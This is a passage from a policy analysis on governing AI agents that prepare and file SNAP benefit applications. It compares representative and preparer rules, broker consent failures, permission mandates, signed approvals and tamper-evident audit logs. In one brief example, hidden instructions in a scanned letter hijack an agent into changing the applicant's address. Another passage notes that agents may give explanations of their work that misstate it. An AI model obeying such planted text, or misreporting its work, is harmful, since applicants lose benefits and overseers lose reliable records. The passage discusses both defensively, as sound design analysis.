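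A vendor has little reason to do any of this while applicants bear the consequences of its mistakes. Evidence can help answer whether a legal duty would change the vendor's behavior, and the United States has come close to testing this with health insurance brokers. The results so far are discouraging, though partly for reasons specific to that market.

### What the existing roles require

Federal regulations put most of the legal risk of using a SNAP authorized representative on the household, although Propel names these representatives among those who "absorb the legal risk". The rules therefore do not fully match Propel's scheme of assisters, preparers and representatives, which suggests that responsibility rises with each role.

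Under the eCFR, an authorized representative can apply for a household and later report changes for it. The representative must be an adult who is "sufficiently aware of relevant household circumstances", and a responsible household member must appoint them in writing. The state must then tell the household that the household will be liable for any overpayment caused by the representative's wrong information, unless the representative is a treatment center or group home acting for its residents. A state can disqualify representatives for up to a year if they knowingly gave false information or misused benefits. If a representative accidentally overlooked three of Maria's pay stubs, the representative would face no penalty under this rule, and Maria would still owe the overpayment.

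Software isn't an adult, so it can't hold this role. States differ on whether an organization can. The Arizona Department of Economic Security's *Nutrition Assistance (NA) Authorized Representative Request* (2024) says an agency cannot be an applicant's representative but an individual who works there can. Missouri accepts an organization once the state has a completed form, according to the Missouri Family Support Division's *ADDING an Authorized Representative or Protective Payee User Guide (SNAP and TA)*. An AI vendor might therefore qualify in some states. That would be bad for Maria, because the vendor would gain wide powers over her case while she would still owe the debt.

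The Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs federal retirement and disability benefits, is stricter about who may act. Under the eCFR's *Representation of Parties*, a representative must be either a lawyer in good standing or another person who has a good reputation and can give the claimant "valuable help". The regulation uses the word "person", and SSA's *Qualifications for and Recognition of Representatives* (2022) instructs staff to recognize only individuals, not firms or other organizations. SSA's *Appointing a Representative* explains that a law firm may receive the fee, but the claimant must appoint someone inside the firm. *New POMS Section On Relations With Attorneys* (2026), a Social Security blog post, quotes the same restriction from a newly amended part of SSA's staff manual and complains that it causes law firms severe problems. Neither an AI agent nor its vendor can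 be a representative before SSA, though one of the vendor's employees could.

That employee would have the duties of a representative, who must not present statements that they know, or should know, to be false or misleading, and must oversee the people who assist them. After a hearing, SSA can suspend a representative for one to five years or disqualify them. The duty to oversee refers to people, so it may not cover software. But a representative who passed on an agent's false income figure without looking at it could well fall under the "should know" test.

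SSA also limits what claimants can delegate. A representative can submit evidence and make requests, but generally can't sign the application itself. But a notice that SSA sends to the representative has the same force as one sent to the claimant. If the representative doesn't read the notice, the claimant can miss a deadline without having seen the notice themselves.

The rules for tax return preparers are closer to this view. Federal tax law defines a preparer as someone who prepares returns for pay or employs others to do so, so a company can be one. The client still owes the tax, but a preparer who understates it by taking an unreasonable position can also owe a penalty of $1,000 or half of what the preparer earned from the return, whichever is greater. The minimum penalty rises to $5,000 if the preparer acted willfully or recklessly.

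Clients also keep the final decision. If a preparer enters the client's PIN on an electronic return, the preparer must have a signed Form 8879 from the client before filing. The form shows the main figures from the return. By signing it, the client declares under penalty of perjury that they have examined the return, and authorizes the preparer to use the PIN as their signature.

A SNAP version of that form could list the household members, the monthly pay and how the preparer calculated it. Maria would approve those entries, the vendor would file the application, and each would be responsible for their part. The software couldn't be the preparer because it can't pay a fine, but lawmakers could make its vendor the preparer.

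Assisters have the lightest role. SSA lets anyone accompany a claimant to an appointment or give casual advice without being appointed. SNAP outreach workers do much more and still aren't representatives, a distinction that caseworkers and community groups often miss, according to Mass Legal Services' *Helping agency vs. an Authorized Representative*. Propel proposes leaving AI agents in the assister role, but agencies would then have few duties to enforce.

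### Intuit's Benefit Assist

Intuit's Benefit Assist shows how little an agency can do when a company files applications outside these rules. This TurboTax feature checked whether low-income users might qualify for SNAP and let them apply for free. Propel reports that Intuit listed itself as the authorized representative and faxed the applications to states, some of which received forms filled only with special characters and symbols.

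A representative must be an adult who knows the household, and Intuit is a company, so its claim to be the representative was doubtful at best. Being the representative would not have made Intuit responsible for mistakes either, because the household would still have had to repay any overpayment.

Propel's account leaves the order of events unclear, but the Food and Nutrition Service's *Guidance to State Agencies on processing SNAP Applications Submitted by Intuit (TurboTax)* (2015) clarifies most of it. The agency learned about Benefit Assist from states that were already receiving applications, and it first advised them by email. Intuit stopped submitting applications on January 30, 2015, for what it called maintenance and refinement. The agency issued its formal memo on February 27. The memo gives no launch date, but if Propel is right that the filings began in 2015, they lasted 30 days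 at most.

In the memo, the agency told states that it had no authority to make Intuit change or halt the program. States had to process any application that had a name, an address and a signature, even if the instructions page or voter registration form was missing. They also had to accept signatures drawn with a mouse or a finger. These rules protected the filing dates of families whose forms were usable. The agency strongly encouraged states to contact applicants whose forms were unusable and offer them another way to apply.

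Intuit cooperated to some extent. It told the agency that it had met senior staff in more than 20 states and would release a better product. But it cooperated by choice and could stop at any time, while states had to sort through the applications and families whose forms arrived blank or garbled could lose days of benefits. The SNAP rules on representatives would still give the agency no power over an AI vendor whose customers sign for themselves.

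### Brokers on the federal Marketplace

The federal health insurance Marketplace, HealthCare.gov, regulates intermediaries much more closely. People use it to buy private insurance, usually with a subsidy that depends on their income and household. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, lets licensed brokers complete applications and enroll people in plans. Insurers generally pay the broker a commission. Brokers need an agreement with CMS to do this work, so CMS can bar them from it.

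Propel counts these brokers as preparers, and they are the closest tested model for AI agents that file applications. A broker enters the same kinds of facts that Maria's agent would, and the consumer vouches for those facts.

Since mid-2023, federal rules (45 CFR 155.220(j)) have required brokers to document that the consumer agreed to their help, and that the consumer reviewed the application and confirmed it was accurate before the broker filed it. CMS's *Consent and Application Review Documentation Requirements for Agents and Brokers* sets out what these records must contain. The consent record must include the scope, purpose and duration of the permission, its date, the names of both parties, and a way to withdraw it. The review record must include an explanation of the legal statements at the end of the application. Brokers must keep both records for at least ten years and give them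 to CMS on request.

The duty starts early, because CMS's *Consumer Consent & Application Review Guide* (2023) requires brokers to have documented consent before they check whether someone has coverage or search for that person on an enrollment website. A recorded call, an email, a text message or a signed form will do. If another broker takes over the application, CMS requires a new consent. BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *New Requirements for Obtaining Consent Prior To Assisting Consumers Have Been Established* also states that brokers can't buy consent from a lead generator, a business that collects the details of possible customers.

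Keeping the two records separate would suit AI agents well, because Maria might allow an agent to read her pay stubs and still disagree with the income figure it produced. But in answers to brokers' questions, CMS (2024) said the review record must show that the broker explained the legal statements but need not include the wording of those statements. An auditor could find a note that the explanation took place and still not know what the consumer heard.

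These duties were already in force when complaints surged. In May 2024, CMS (2024) described brokers who had switched people to different plans, or signed them up for coverage, without their knowledge. According to agency figures reported in the National Law Review, 134,368 complaints in the first half of that year came from people who said a broker had enrolled them without consent, and another 73,884 were about unauthorized plan changes. Together that is 208,252 complaints, or about 13 for every 1,000 of the 16.4 million people who had chosen plans on the platform. The total may count some people twice, and it probably leaves out others who never noticed, since many subsidized plans cost the consumer nothing and so produce no bill.

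The record-keeping rule did little to stop a dishonest broker, who could file first and produce the paperwork only if CMS asked for it. In May, CMS had warned brokers that they could face suspension, termination or fines, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2024). By July it had issued 200 suspensions, roughly one for every 1,000 complaints. That ratio suggests how much harm brokers could do before CMS caught them, though it doesn't show how many offenders escaped, because one broker can generate hundreds of complaints.

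On July 19, 2024, CMS's system began blocking brokers from changing an enrollment unless they were already associated with it (CMS, 2024). An outside broker must join a three-way call with the consumer and the Marketplace call center, or leave the consumer to make the change without the broker.

The block probably made unauthorized plan switches harder. It offers less protection against false new enrollments, which drew more complaints, because a person with no existing enrollment has nothing for it to protect.

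GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the system in 2026 and found the consent checks still weak. The 2024 procedures don't always apply, and CMS takes only limited steps to verify the consumer's identity. Brokers can still open the records of consumers they have no connection with. CMS doesn't tell consumers about everything brokers do in their names, so some can't know they have reason to complain. Even so, complaints about unauthorized enrollments and plan switches rose more than fourfold from 2023 through 2025.

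Complaints are an imperfect measure. Publicity encourages people to come forward, and some discover a false enrollment only months later, when they do their taxes. Still, a fourfold rise is hard to square with the idea that the new duties had brought the abuse under control. The clearest improvement is that CMS can now demand a specific document and act against a broker who doesn't have it. A 2025 rule also set the standard of proof for ending a broker's agreement: CMS must show that a violation is more likely than not. (A federal court in Maryland put several other parts of that rule on hold in August 2025.)

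Commissions explain part of the trouble, because a broker can get paid for enrolling a stranger. SNAP pays nobody for bringing in an application, so AI vendors would have less to gain from false filings than brokers do, unless someone started paying them for each completed enrollment. A health plan might, since it earns money from every member. Honest mistakes are the more likely problem with AI agents, and duties may work better against those because a vendor that wants to comply can fix its software. The Marketplace figures provide little evidence on this point, since they mostly concern brokers who acted without permission.

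### Whether liability would drive free tools away

Many of the people who most need help can't pay for it. A nonprofit that runs a free agent earns nothing from an application and might shut the agent down to avoid fines or the cost of insurance. A commercial vendor might turn away people with uneven wages or complicated households (Maria has both), because errors are most likely in those cases. Nobody has yet imposed such duties on benefits software, so it is hard to say how many tools would disappear.

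Duties can vary with the helper's role, as they already do at Social Security. A friend who gives casual advice needs no approval. Someone who wants to act as a representative must register and meet the test of good character. Non-lawyers who want SSA to pay their fee directly out of the claimant's back payments face the strictest requirements. They must have a degree or four years' relevant experience, pass a background check and a written exam, carry malpractice insurance and keep up their training.

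A similar scale for AI vendors could look like this:

| What the agent does | What its vendor would owe |
|---|---|
| Explains rules and letters | Correct errors it knows about, and tell people they are dealing with software |
| Drafts answers for the applicant to file | Also test the agent on realistic cases, publish the error rates, and show the source of each answer |
| Files applications or reports changes itself | Also register, carry insurance, and keep proof of consent and of the applicant's review |

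A small charity could stay in the first two rows without buying insurance. The size of the operation should also count, because one software fault can affect thousands of households. SNAP rules already allow states to limit how many households an authorized representative may act for.

Whether the user pays is a poor basis for the scale. Tax law relies on this distinction, which makes sense for a neighbor who helps with a return. But Benefit Assist was free to its users, and the large company that made it had ample resources to test it first.

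The scale also leaves a gap if duties depend on who files. Maria's vendor could escape the heaviest duties by leaving her to press "Submit" herself. Tax law avoids this by attaching the penalties to preparation, and a benefits rule could do the same in the second row. The vendor would then answer for mistakes it could have caught, such as ignoring three pay stubs it had, while Maria would answer for what only she could know, such as whether her brother cooks for himself. General-purpose agents are harder to cover because their vendors may not know that a customer is applying for SNAP, and the state may see no sign that the applicant used an agent.

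States also can't shut out vendors the way CMS can lock a broker out of its system, because a SNAP office must accept any application that meets the legal minimum, whoever typed it. That rule should stay, since rejecting Maria's form because her vendor hadn't registered would punish her for the vendor's failure. The state must instead penalize the vendor, through a fine or the loss of any special connection to the state's systems, and keep Maria's filing date. In most cases this would probably take new legislation.

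A company that a state had barred could also return under another name, so a register should list a responsible person for each vendor. SSA has a limited version of this for firms that receive representatives' fees. Each firm selects a "point of contact", a person who takes on their own duties and whom SSA can discipline.

Even with registration, Maria might not know that someone had filed in her name. The state should notify her of every application or change it receives, using contact details the vendor cannot alter, and give her a quick way to report one she didn't approve.

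## Fourth view: the applicant grants limited permission, and the agency checks and records each act

A legal duty on the vendor works mainly after something has gone wrong. Supporters of a fourth view want the agency's systems to block unauthorized acts before they take effect. Maria would tell the state what her agent may do and until when, and the state would check each request against that permission before acting on it. If the agent tried to report her wages without her agreement, the state would refuse the report without needing to know whether the cause was a bug, a misunderstanding or a dishonest vendor.

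### Know Your Agent

Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, sets out this approach in his *Know Your Agent* briefing of August 2026. When an agent asks a public service to do something consequential, the service asks three questions:

1. Who sent this? The service checks the digital signature of the agent's operator.
2. What did the person allow? The permission must cover this exact action, and it must still be in force.
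3. What are the service's own limits? The service can cap amounts, rule out some actions, and ask the person "are you sure?" before anything unusual or irreversible.

If the request passes, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt so they can see what the agent did and challenge it. If it fails, the service refuses it and gives a reason.

The first check needs some adjustment for SNAP. Loosemore's rule is "No signature, no entry", but a state can't turn away an application that meets the legal minimum. The state could keep an unsigned agent out of a special channel for software, though it would still have to date and process an application that arrived another way.

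Knowing why an agent was refused also matters more in benefits than in shopping, because each day of delay can cost Maria money. *RADAR*, a World Bank study of 166 countries (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), points out that when a website blocks an agent, the user learns only that the task was not completed. A state that turns Maria's agent away should tell her so directly and show her how to file the minimal application herself.

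Most online services now rely on the login. When Maria signs in, the website gives her browser a small file called a cookie, which the browser sends back with every click. An agent working in the same browser sends the same cookie from the same device. Loosemore therefore treats a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, but not that a human performed the action. If the state later accused Maria of ticking a false statement, its login records would show that the box was ticked from her account, but not whether she had seen the statement.

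### A separate key for the agent

If Maria shared her password, the agent could do everything she can do in her account. In *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, lists this exposure of passwords and other credentials among the problems it wants to solve.

A standard called OAuth already lets people give software access without giving it their password. With OAuth, the agent would send Maria to the state's own login page, where she would sign in, see which permissions the agent had requested, and accept or refuse them. If she accepted, the state would issue the agent a token, a string of characters that works as a limited key. The agent would attach the token to each request, and the state could cancel it without changing Maria's password.

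Agent developers have started to adopt this method. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the technology, reports that the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data, added OAuth support for web connections in January 2026. The protocol's version of OAuth does not allow software to collect a user's password and exchange it for a token.

*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes a design in which each of a user's agents gets its own temporary keys, depending on how much the user trusts it. In its example, a user called Alice has a business agent, a personal agent and a casual one. Maria might have one agent for her benefits and another for buying groceries. If the grocery agent misbehaved, she could cut off its access without stopping work on her SNAP case.

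The state also needs to know whose software is making each request. A vendor can prove this by signing its agent's requests with a secret key and publishing a matching key that anyone can use to check the signatures. A valid signature shows that the vendor sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way.

A valid signature doesn't show that the agent does its job reliably. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says that for banks, an identity credential establishes who is acting and with what authority, but reliability needs separate evidence. An agent with a valid signature could still read only one of Maria's four pay stubs.

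### Maria's mandate

OAuth permissions can be as broad as "manage your account". Maria needs a more exact permission and a record of it. A mandate is a recorded permission that states which acts an agent may perform, within what limits and until when. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a mandate that software can read and the person signs digitally. The mandate puts each act into one of three classes: the agent may do it alone, must get the person's confirmation first, or may not do it at all. The system refuses any act that the mandate doesn't cover.

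Suppose Maria files her minimal application on March 3, 2027. Her mandate for the rest of the work could look like this:

| Part of the mandate | Maria's choice |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The SNAP application she filed on March 3 |
| Agent | The vendor's benefits agent, using its own key |
| May do alone | Read the form and the case status; save draft answers; upload documents |
| Must ask first | Replace or delete a document already uploaded |
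| May not do | Sign or submit; report income or any other change; change bank details, contact details or notice settings; withdraw the application; ask for or drop a hearing; pass the work to another agent |
| Limit | 20 uploads |
| Ends | April 2, 2027, or earlier if Maria cancels it |

The agent may still draft an answer about Maria's income, but the ban on reporting income stops it from sending the figure to the state as her statement. Bank details matter if she also claims cash assistance. For SNAP, which arrives on a card, the bigger danger is a change of address, because a replacement card might then go to someone else.

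Ordinary code must be able to test every rule in the mandate. "No more than 20 uploads" works, but "upload only relevant documents" doesn't, because the code can't test for relevance. Racioppi deliberately restricts the rules to simple tests such as exact matches, lists and number ranges. Deciding whether to allow a request doesn't involve a language model.

That separation protects Maria if someone hijacks the agent. A scanned letter might contain hidden instructions to change her mailing address, and the agent might follow them. The state's check would still block the change, because text in a letter can't alter the mandate.

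*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposed login system for agents, lists more checks for each request. The agent's key must still be valid, the request must be new rather than a copy of an old one, and the mandate must match the one on file. The service also checks that a counter has risen each time the agent uses its key. If it hasn't, someone may have copied the key, so the service cancels the key.

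Some requests are harmless on their own but dangerous in combination. For example, an address change and a request for a replacement card in the same evening may indicate theft. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a research survey, describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of the session so that it can reject forbidden combinations. A state could check for a card request that follows an address change in the same way.

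None of these checks would catch the mistake about Maria's pay. The agent is allowed to save draft answers, so it could save one that puts her income at $1,238 a month instead of $1,651. Racioppi acknowledges that a mandate limits an agent's authority but can't supply judgment. Maria or a helper still has to compare the draft with her pay stubs.

The mandate wouldn't make the agent her legal representative either. Racioppi models his version on the Italian law of agency, in which one person acts in another's name, but he says this legal reading is not settled.

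### Confirming a binding act somewhere else

An agent can click "Submit" from Maria's account, so the state needs better evidence that she agreed. It could send the finished application to an app on her phone, which would show her a household of two, $1,651 a month and the full legal statement, then ask her to approve it with her fingerprint. The agent's own chat window would be the wrong place for her approval, because faulty software could show her one figure and send the state another.

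Payment companies have had to solve a similar problem. Google began the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. Its technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires ordinary code to display the purchase details and collect the shopper's approval, without depending on a language model.

AP2 also ties the approval to exactly what the shopper saw by using a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Changing a single digit of the text changes the hash. The state could calculate a hash when Maria approves the application and again when it arrives. If the agent had changed $1,651 to $1,238 in between, the hashes wouldn't match and the state would ask her again.

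Each approval should also work only once. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites researchers who added this rule to the payment scheme AP2 because an approval could otherwise be replayed when many requests arrive together. Without this rule, someone could reuse Maria's approval of a change report months later, when her hours were different.

A texted code is weak confirmation if the agent can read Maria's messages, and a fingerprint or face scan is stronger. People without a suitable phone could confirm by calling the office, where a worker could read out the main answers and take the spoken signature that states already accept. The health insurance Marketplace similarly requires the consumer to join a call before an outside broker changes a plan.

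The state should request approval only for binding acts. If Maria had to approve every upload on her phone, she would soon stop reading the requests. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues), an OpenID Foundation whitepaper from October 2025, lists this "consent fatigue" among problems for the future.

### Ending the agent's access

A mandate should expire automatically, because people forget what they have authorized. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task. Thirty days is reasonable for Maria, since the state has 30 days to decide a straightforward application.

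But if the state asked for more proof on March 28 and gave her ten days, the deadline would be April 7, five days after the agent lost access. The agent should warn her before the mandate expires so she can renew it or upload the proof herself. The expiry must not affect the application.

Maria should also be able to cancel her permission early. The state's website could list every agent with access to her case, with a button to stop each one, and staff could do the same for her by telephone. She shouldn't have to go through the vendor, since she may no longer trust it.

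Cancellation works only if it reaches every part of the state's system. If the document upload service updated its list of cancelled mandates once a day, the agent might keep uploading until the next morning. Racioppi proposes a maximum age for that list, after which the system refuses all requests until it gets a fresh copy. *Agent Authenticator* would also cancel access automatically in some cases, such as a break in the agent's record of its actions.

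Cancelling a mandate doesn't delete the data the agent already has. Copies of Maria's pay stubs may remain on the vendor's servers, so she needs a separate right to have them deleted. If she shared her password, she must also change it.

### How far the payment model carries over

AP2 lets a shopper either see and approve the final purchase or set conditions in advance and leave. For the second case, the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The agent later fills in the actual purchase and signs it with its own key, and the merchant checks it against the conditions. A merchant who has doubts can require the shopper to come back and confirm.

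Benefits agencies could copy the first arrangement almost unchanged. The second suits them badly. A merchant can see that $940 is less than $1,000, but a state can't tell from a mandate whether $1,651 is Maria's true pay or whether her brother cooks for himself. A permission to "report my income whenever it changes" would give the state no limit to check, and a report made under it could reduce her benefit. An advance permission might be safe for a narrow task, such as uploading a pay stub that the state has asked for.

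Mistakes are also easier to undo in shopping than in a benefits application. A merchant can usually take back the wrong shoes, but Maria has made a statement under penalty of perjury. Loosemore himself says he doesn't yet know whether the approach will work in benefits.

AP2 has an option that allows a trusted agent provider to sign with its own key in place of the user's. This would be a poor fit for binding acts in a benefit case, because the state would have to rely on the vendor's word that Maria had agreed. Her approval should depend on something that she controls and the vendor doesn't.

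### What standards bodies and agencies have so far

Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper is about agents that can access enterprise systems. A state doesn't control the agent in Maria's browser the way a company controls the agents its staff use.

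The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference session, scheduled for November 10, on NIST's next steps. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, has taken a similarly practical approach. Its whitepaper recommends proven protocols such as OAuth 2.0, according to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*. The whitepaper leaves open how permission should last when an agent works for long periods without the user, as it would in a benefit case that runs for months.

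In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on how agents should identify themselves. The group started from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent scheme. Visa has its own protocol for identifying agents to merchants, and many agent software vendors issue identifiers in their own formats. A state that built its system around one of these now might have to rebuild it in a few years.

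Benefits agencies already have some of the simpler parts of this approach. SNAP offices confirm application withdrawals with the household and offer applicants a copy of what they filed. BenefitsCal's marker for AI-assisted applications amounts to a basic declaration without a signature or a mandate. None of these measures checks whether an agent had permission for a particular act.

The more advanced parts have come mainly from payment schemes and research designs. Racioppi's system was still under construction in August 2026, and he reported no test results. He plans to measure how often people abandon a request for confirmation, which would be especially useful to know for benefits.

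*Designing for delegation* (2025), an essay by Ad Hoc, which designs government digital services, advises agencies to work out how delegation should look to users without committing to a particular AI technology. A page that shows who has access to a case would be a good start. It would help people who rely on a relative or a charity as well as those who use an agent.

Many government websites aren't ready to admit agents. Jordan and colleagues tested whether agents could reach the official page for a birth certificate or, failing that, a passport. In all 166 countries, agents scored lower on this task than chatbots did on describing public services. The agent test didn't cover benefits, and the researchers accept that some of the barriers may be legitimate security measures.

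### What the audit trail should contain

If Maria disputes an overpayment, she will need two records to show what the agent did and what she agreed to. The state's record covers the requests it received, the mandate it checked, its decision and Maria's confirmation. The vendor's record covers what happened earlier, including the documents the agent opened and the text it showed her.

The vendor's record should have an entry for every answer that could affect her eligibility. The entry below is for her pay and was written when she submitted the application.

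| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Gross monthly income |
| Answer submitted | $1,651 |
| Sources | Pay stubs of February 5, 12, 19 and 26, 2027; Maria's answers below |
| Relevant documents not used | None |
| Calculation | ($352 + $480 + $416 + $288) ÷ 4 × 4.3 |
| Drafted | March 9, 6:42 p.m., by benefits agent 3.2 with model version 2027-02-15 |
| Text shown to Maria | "Your pay averaged $384 a week, or about $1,651 a month before tax. Is this all the pay you had? Do you expect your hours to stay about the same?" |
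| Her answers | "Yes" to both, 6:44 p.m. |
| Permission | Mandate of March 3, "save draft answers" |
| Submitted | By Maria, 7:05 p.m., after a fingerprint check on her phone |
| Copy | The application as the state received it, with the confirmation number |
| Seal | Hash of this entry together with the hash of the entry before it |

If version 2027-02-15 of the model turned out to skip older pay stubs, the vendor could use the recorded version to find and warn everyone whose application it had drafted. The record also needs the exact text Maria saw, in the language the agent used, because that is what she agreed to. A note that she "approved income" would not show whether she had seen an amount.

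The entry has no field for the agent's reasons. Caseworkers at First 5 Riverside see the agent's explanation of why it chose each piece of data. This can help them decide where to look, but it is much weaker as evidence. A language model writes its explanation as it writes everything else, by producing plausible text, and the explanation may not match what led to the answer. An agent that had opened one pay stub could still write that it had "reviewed the applicant's recent pay".

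The software around the model should therefore record which files the agent opened. Opening a file doesn't prove that the agent used it, so the calculation is the most useful line in the entry. Anyone with the stubs can repeat it. If the answer had been $1,238, they would find that it equals the latest week's $288 multiplied by 4.3.

### Making changes to the record visible

A vendor facing a claim for damages would have a motive to edit its records. The seal in the last row makes that harder. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing one entry breaks the link to every later entry. Corrections go in as new entries, and the original stays readable.

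A vendor that held the only copy could still rewrite the whole chain. Racioppi's system regularly sends a summary hash to an outside service that records the time, so any later rewriting would show. He concedes that the operator could still suppress entries made since the last summary. A simpler safeguard for Maria would be to send her a full copy as soon as she submits and give the state that copy's hash. The vendor then couldn't change its version without contradicting hers.

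These methods protect an entry only after the software has written it. They can't show that the entry was accurate or that the agent recorded everything. Racioppi tries to make the record complete by routing all of the agent's requests through a single checkpoint that keeps the log. But an agent that clicks through an ordinary website in Maria's browser may never pass through such a checkpoint.

### Who may read the record, and for how long

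A detailed record can expose far more than the application does. Maria's bank statement might show payments to a clinic, and the chat might include remarks about her brother that the state never asked for. The vendor should record that the agent used the statement but not store another image of every page.

Racioppi's design can store a hash in place of a sensitive value. If a dispute arises, Maria can produce the original, and anyone can check that it gives the same hash. A hash alone doesn't protect short numbers. A Social Security number has only nine digits, so a computer could hash every possible number and find the match. Adding a long random value to the number before hashing it prevents this, as long as the vendor keeps that value secret.

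The record could also be used against Maria. Suppose she first tells the agent that her brother eats with them "most nights", then remembers that he has been buying his own food since January. Her final answer may be right, but an investigator could treat the first remark as a sign that she changed her story. A log might also show that she saw the correct income figure and lowered it. But it could clear her if it showed that the agent left out her pay stubs and never told her.

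Because of this, the state should by default receive only the application, the mandate and Maria's confirmation. Maria should get the full record free, in a form she can understand, and be able to share it with an adviser. Vendor staff should open it only to help her or to investigate a fault. If the state wants the drafts and chats, it should have to ask Maria or use a formal legal process, and the vendor should tell her about the request unless the law forbids it. A vendor can't promise complete secrecy, since a court may order it to hand over the record.

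There is no established retention period for these records. The AP2 specification does not cover retention. Marketplace brokers keep consent records for ten years, but that would be a long time to store images of a family's bank statements. It would be better to set a separate period for each part of the record. The vendor could delete screenshots and chats once the state had decided the case and the 90 days for requesting a hearing had passed, unless there was a dispute. It could keep the short entries for as long as the state can still claim an overpayment for those months. Maria could keep her own copy as long as she liked.

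### When the agent doesn't declare itself

The main objection to this view is that an agent can avoid the system by acting as Maria. If she lets the agent work in her own browser, it presents no signature or mandate, and the state sees an ordinary logged-in applicant. Schmitz and colleagues note that an application completed with an agent's help may look identical to any other when the form consists of short, structured fields. They also report that CAPTCHAs no longer reliably identify human visitors.

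A system that governed only declared agents would therefore burden the more careful vendors and miss the rest.

Loosemore's answer is to put limits on the act itself, whoever or whatever performs it. The state doesn't have to know whether software clicked the button in order to ask Maria to confirm her application on her phone. The SNAP rule on withdrawals already works this way. The same approach could cover other acts:

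| Act | Control that applies to everyone |
|---|---|
| Submitting an application or renewal | Show the main answers again through a separate channel and ask for approval |
| Reporting a change that may lower the benefit | Show the likely effect before the applicant confirms |
| Changing an address, phone number or email | Notify the old address or number as well as the new one |
| Changing bank details | Confirm separately, and hold the change briefly so that the applicant can object |
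| Withdrawing an application or hearing request | Contact the applicant, and leave time to undo it |

These controls protect Maria from a careless agent and from a thief who has her password. But if her old bank account has closed, a delay in changing the details could leave her without money for the week, so staff must be able to lift the hold after speaking to her. An agent that fully controls her phone might also tap "approve" for her. A fingerprint check would prevent this unless the agent can get around it, for example by using a PIN that Maria has shared.

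Controls on acts also can't do everything the mandate does. They can't confine an undeclared agent to Maria's SNAP case if the same account holds her Medicaid records, and she could dismiss the agent only by changing her password. The state's log would record everything under her name, so only the vendor's record would distinguish her actions from the software's.

States could encourage agents to declare themselves by offering something useful in return. A declared agent might get a direct connection for saving drafts, so that it wouldn't have to finish before a 15-minute timeout, and clear error messages when an upload failed. Maria would get the list of agents and the button to stop each one. The offer would work only if the state promised not to treat her application with more suspicion because software had helped prepare it.

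## Fifth view: the agency should do more, so that applicants delegate less

The other four views take the application as it stands and disagree about who should check, file or authorize it. Supporters of a fifth view want the agency to make applying easier, so that Maria needs less help. If the agency guided her through the claim, she wouldn't have to give a private company access to her account. If it already knew her wages, she would have less to enter and would make fewer mistakes.

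An agency could supply its own AI agent, as the United Kingdom is trying to do, or use the data it already holds to enroll people and renew their benefits without an application. The evidence for automatic enrollment is much better, but SNAP's rules make it hard to use in Maria's case.

### The GOV.UK pilot

GOV.UK is the UK government's website and app. In January 2026 the government announced that Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, would help build an assistant for it. According to the press release, *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, the work starts with career advice and help finding a job. Using the assistant is optional.

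Anthropic describes "an agentic system designed to go beyond answering questions". It is meant to help people get training, tell them what support exists and direct them to the right service. It would also remember earlier conversations, and Anthropic promises users full control over what it remembers and a way to opt out at any time. The company's engineers work alongside the Government Digital Service (GDS) so that government can later maintain the system alone.

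None of these tasks is a binding act. If an assistant directs a jobseeker to Universal Credit, the jobseeker still has to make the claim. The government's wider plan goes further. *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* suggests that an agent could change the address on someone's digital driving licence, register them with a new doctor and put them in the right constituency to vote. If trials go well, a national rollout could begin in late 2027.

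On March 16, the technology minister Ian Murray said in *Government Departments* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that GDS was running the pilot and that it would conclude soon. The question was about user satisfaction, call center volumes and accuracy. Murray gave no figures but said the final reporting would consider accuracy and value. The UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026), which covers January to March, does not mention the pilot.

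These accounts also don't explain how the assistant records consent. Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2026), in *Electronic Government*, told the House of Lords that partnerships with AI companies build in data protection from the start. That policy is reasonable, but a jobseeker who lets the assistant remember a conversation hasn't agreed to let it read their tax records or send a form. Each of those needs its own permission, much as in Maria's mandate.

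### GOV.UK Chat and the experiments around it

GOV.UK Chat, a different product that also runs on Claude, answers questions but doesn't act for anyone. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* announced its launch in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. Users sign in with a government account and opt in. If they ask what Pension Credit is, for example, Chat answers from official guidance and can link to a benefits eligibility checker. In early trials, demand was strongest for help with tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

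GOV.UK Chat is designed to answer only from government guidance. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that some users in a pilot on the website got no answer because of how they phrased their question. Giving no answer is safer than guessing, but someone who asks about help with rent and gets no answer may conclude that no help is available.

GDS is also working out how an agent that acts for people should behave. In *Hello from GOV.UK AI Studio*, Bartwicki introduces the team doing this, which has built prototypes of agents that connect to departments' systems and of ways to ask permission to use data. One idea came from watching Citizens Advice advisers print a plan and lay it on the table so that the client could point to and question parts of it. In *How might AI agents make work visible?*, Downs turns this into a list of tasks on a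 screen. Each task is one action, such as updating an address. The user can open it to see what it requires, its consequences and why the agent suggested it, then decide whether to go ahead.

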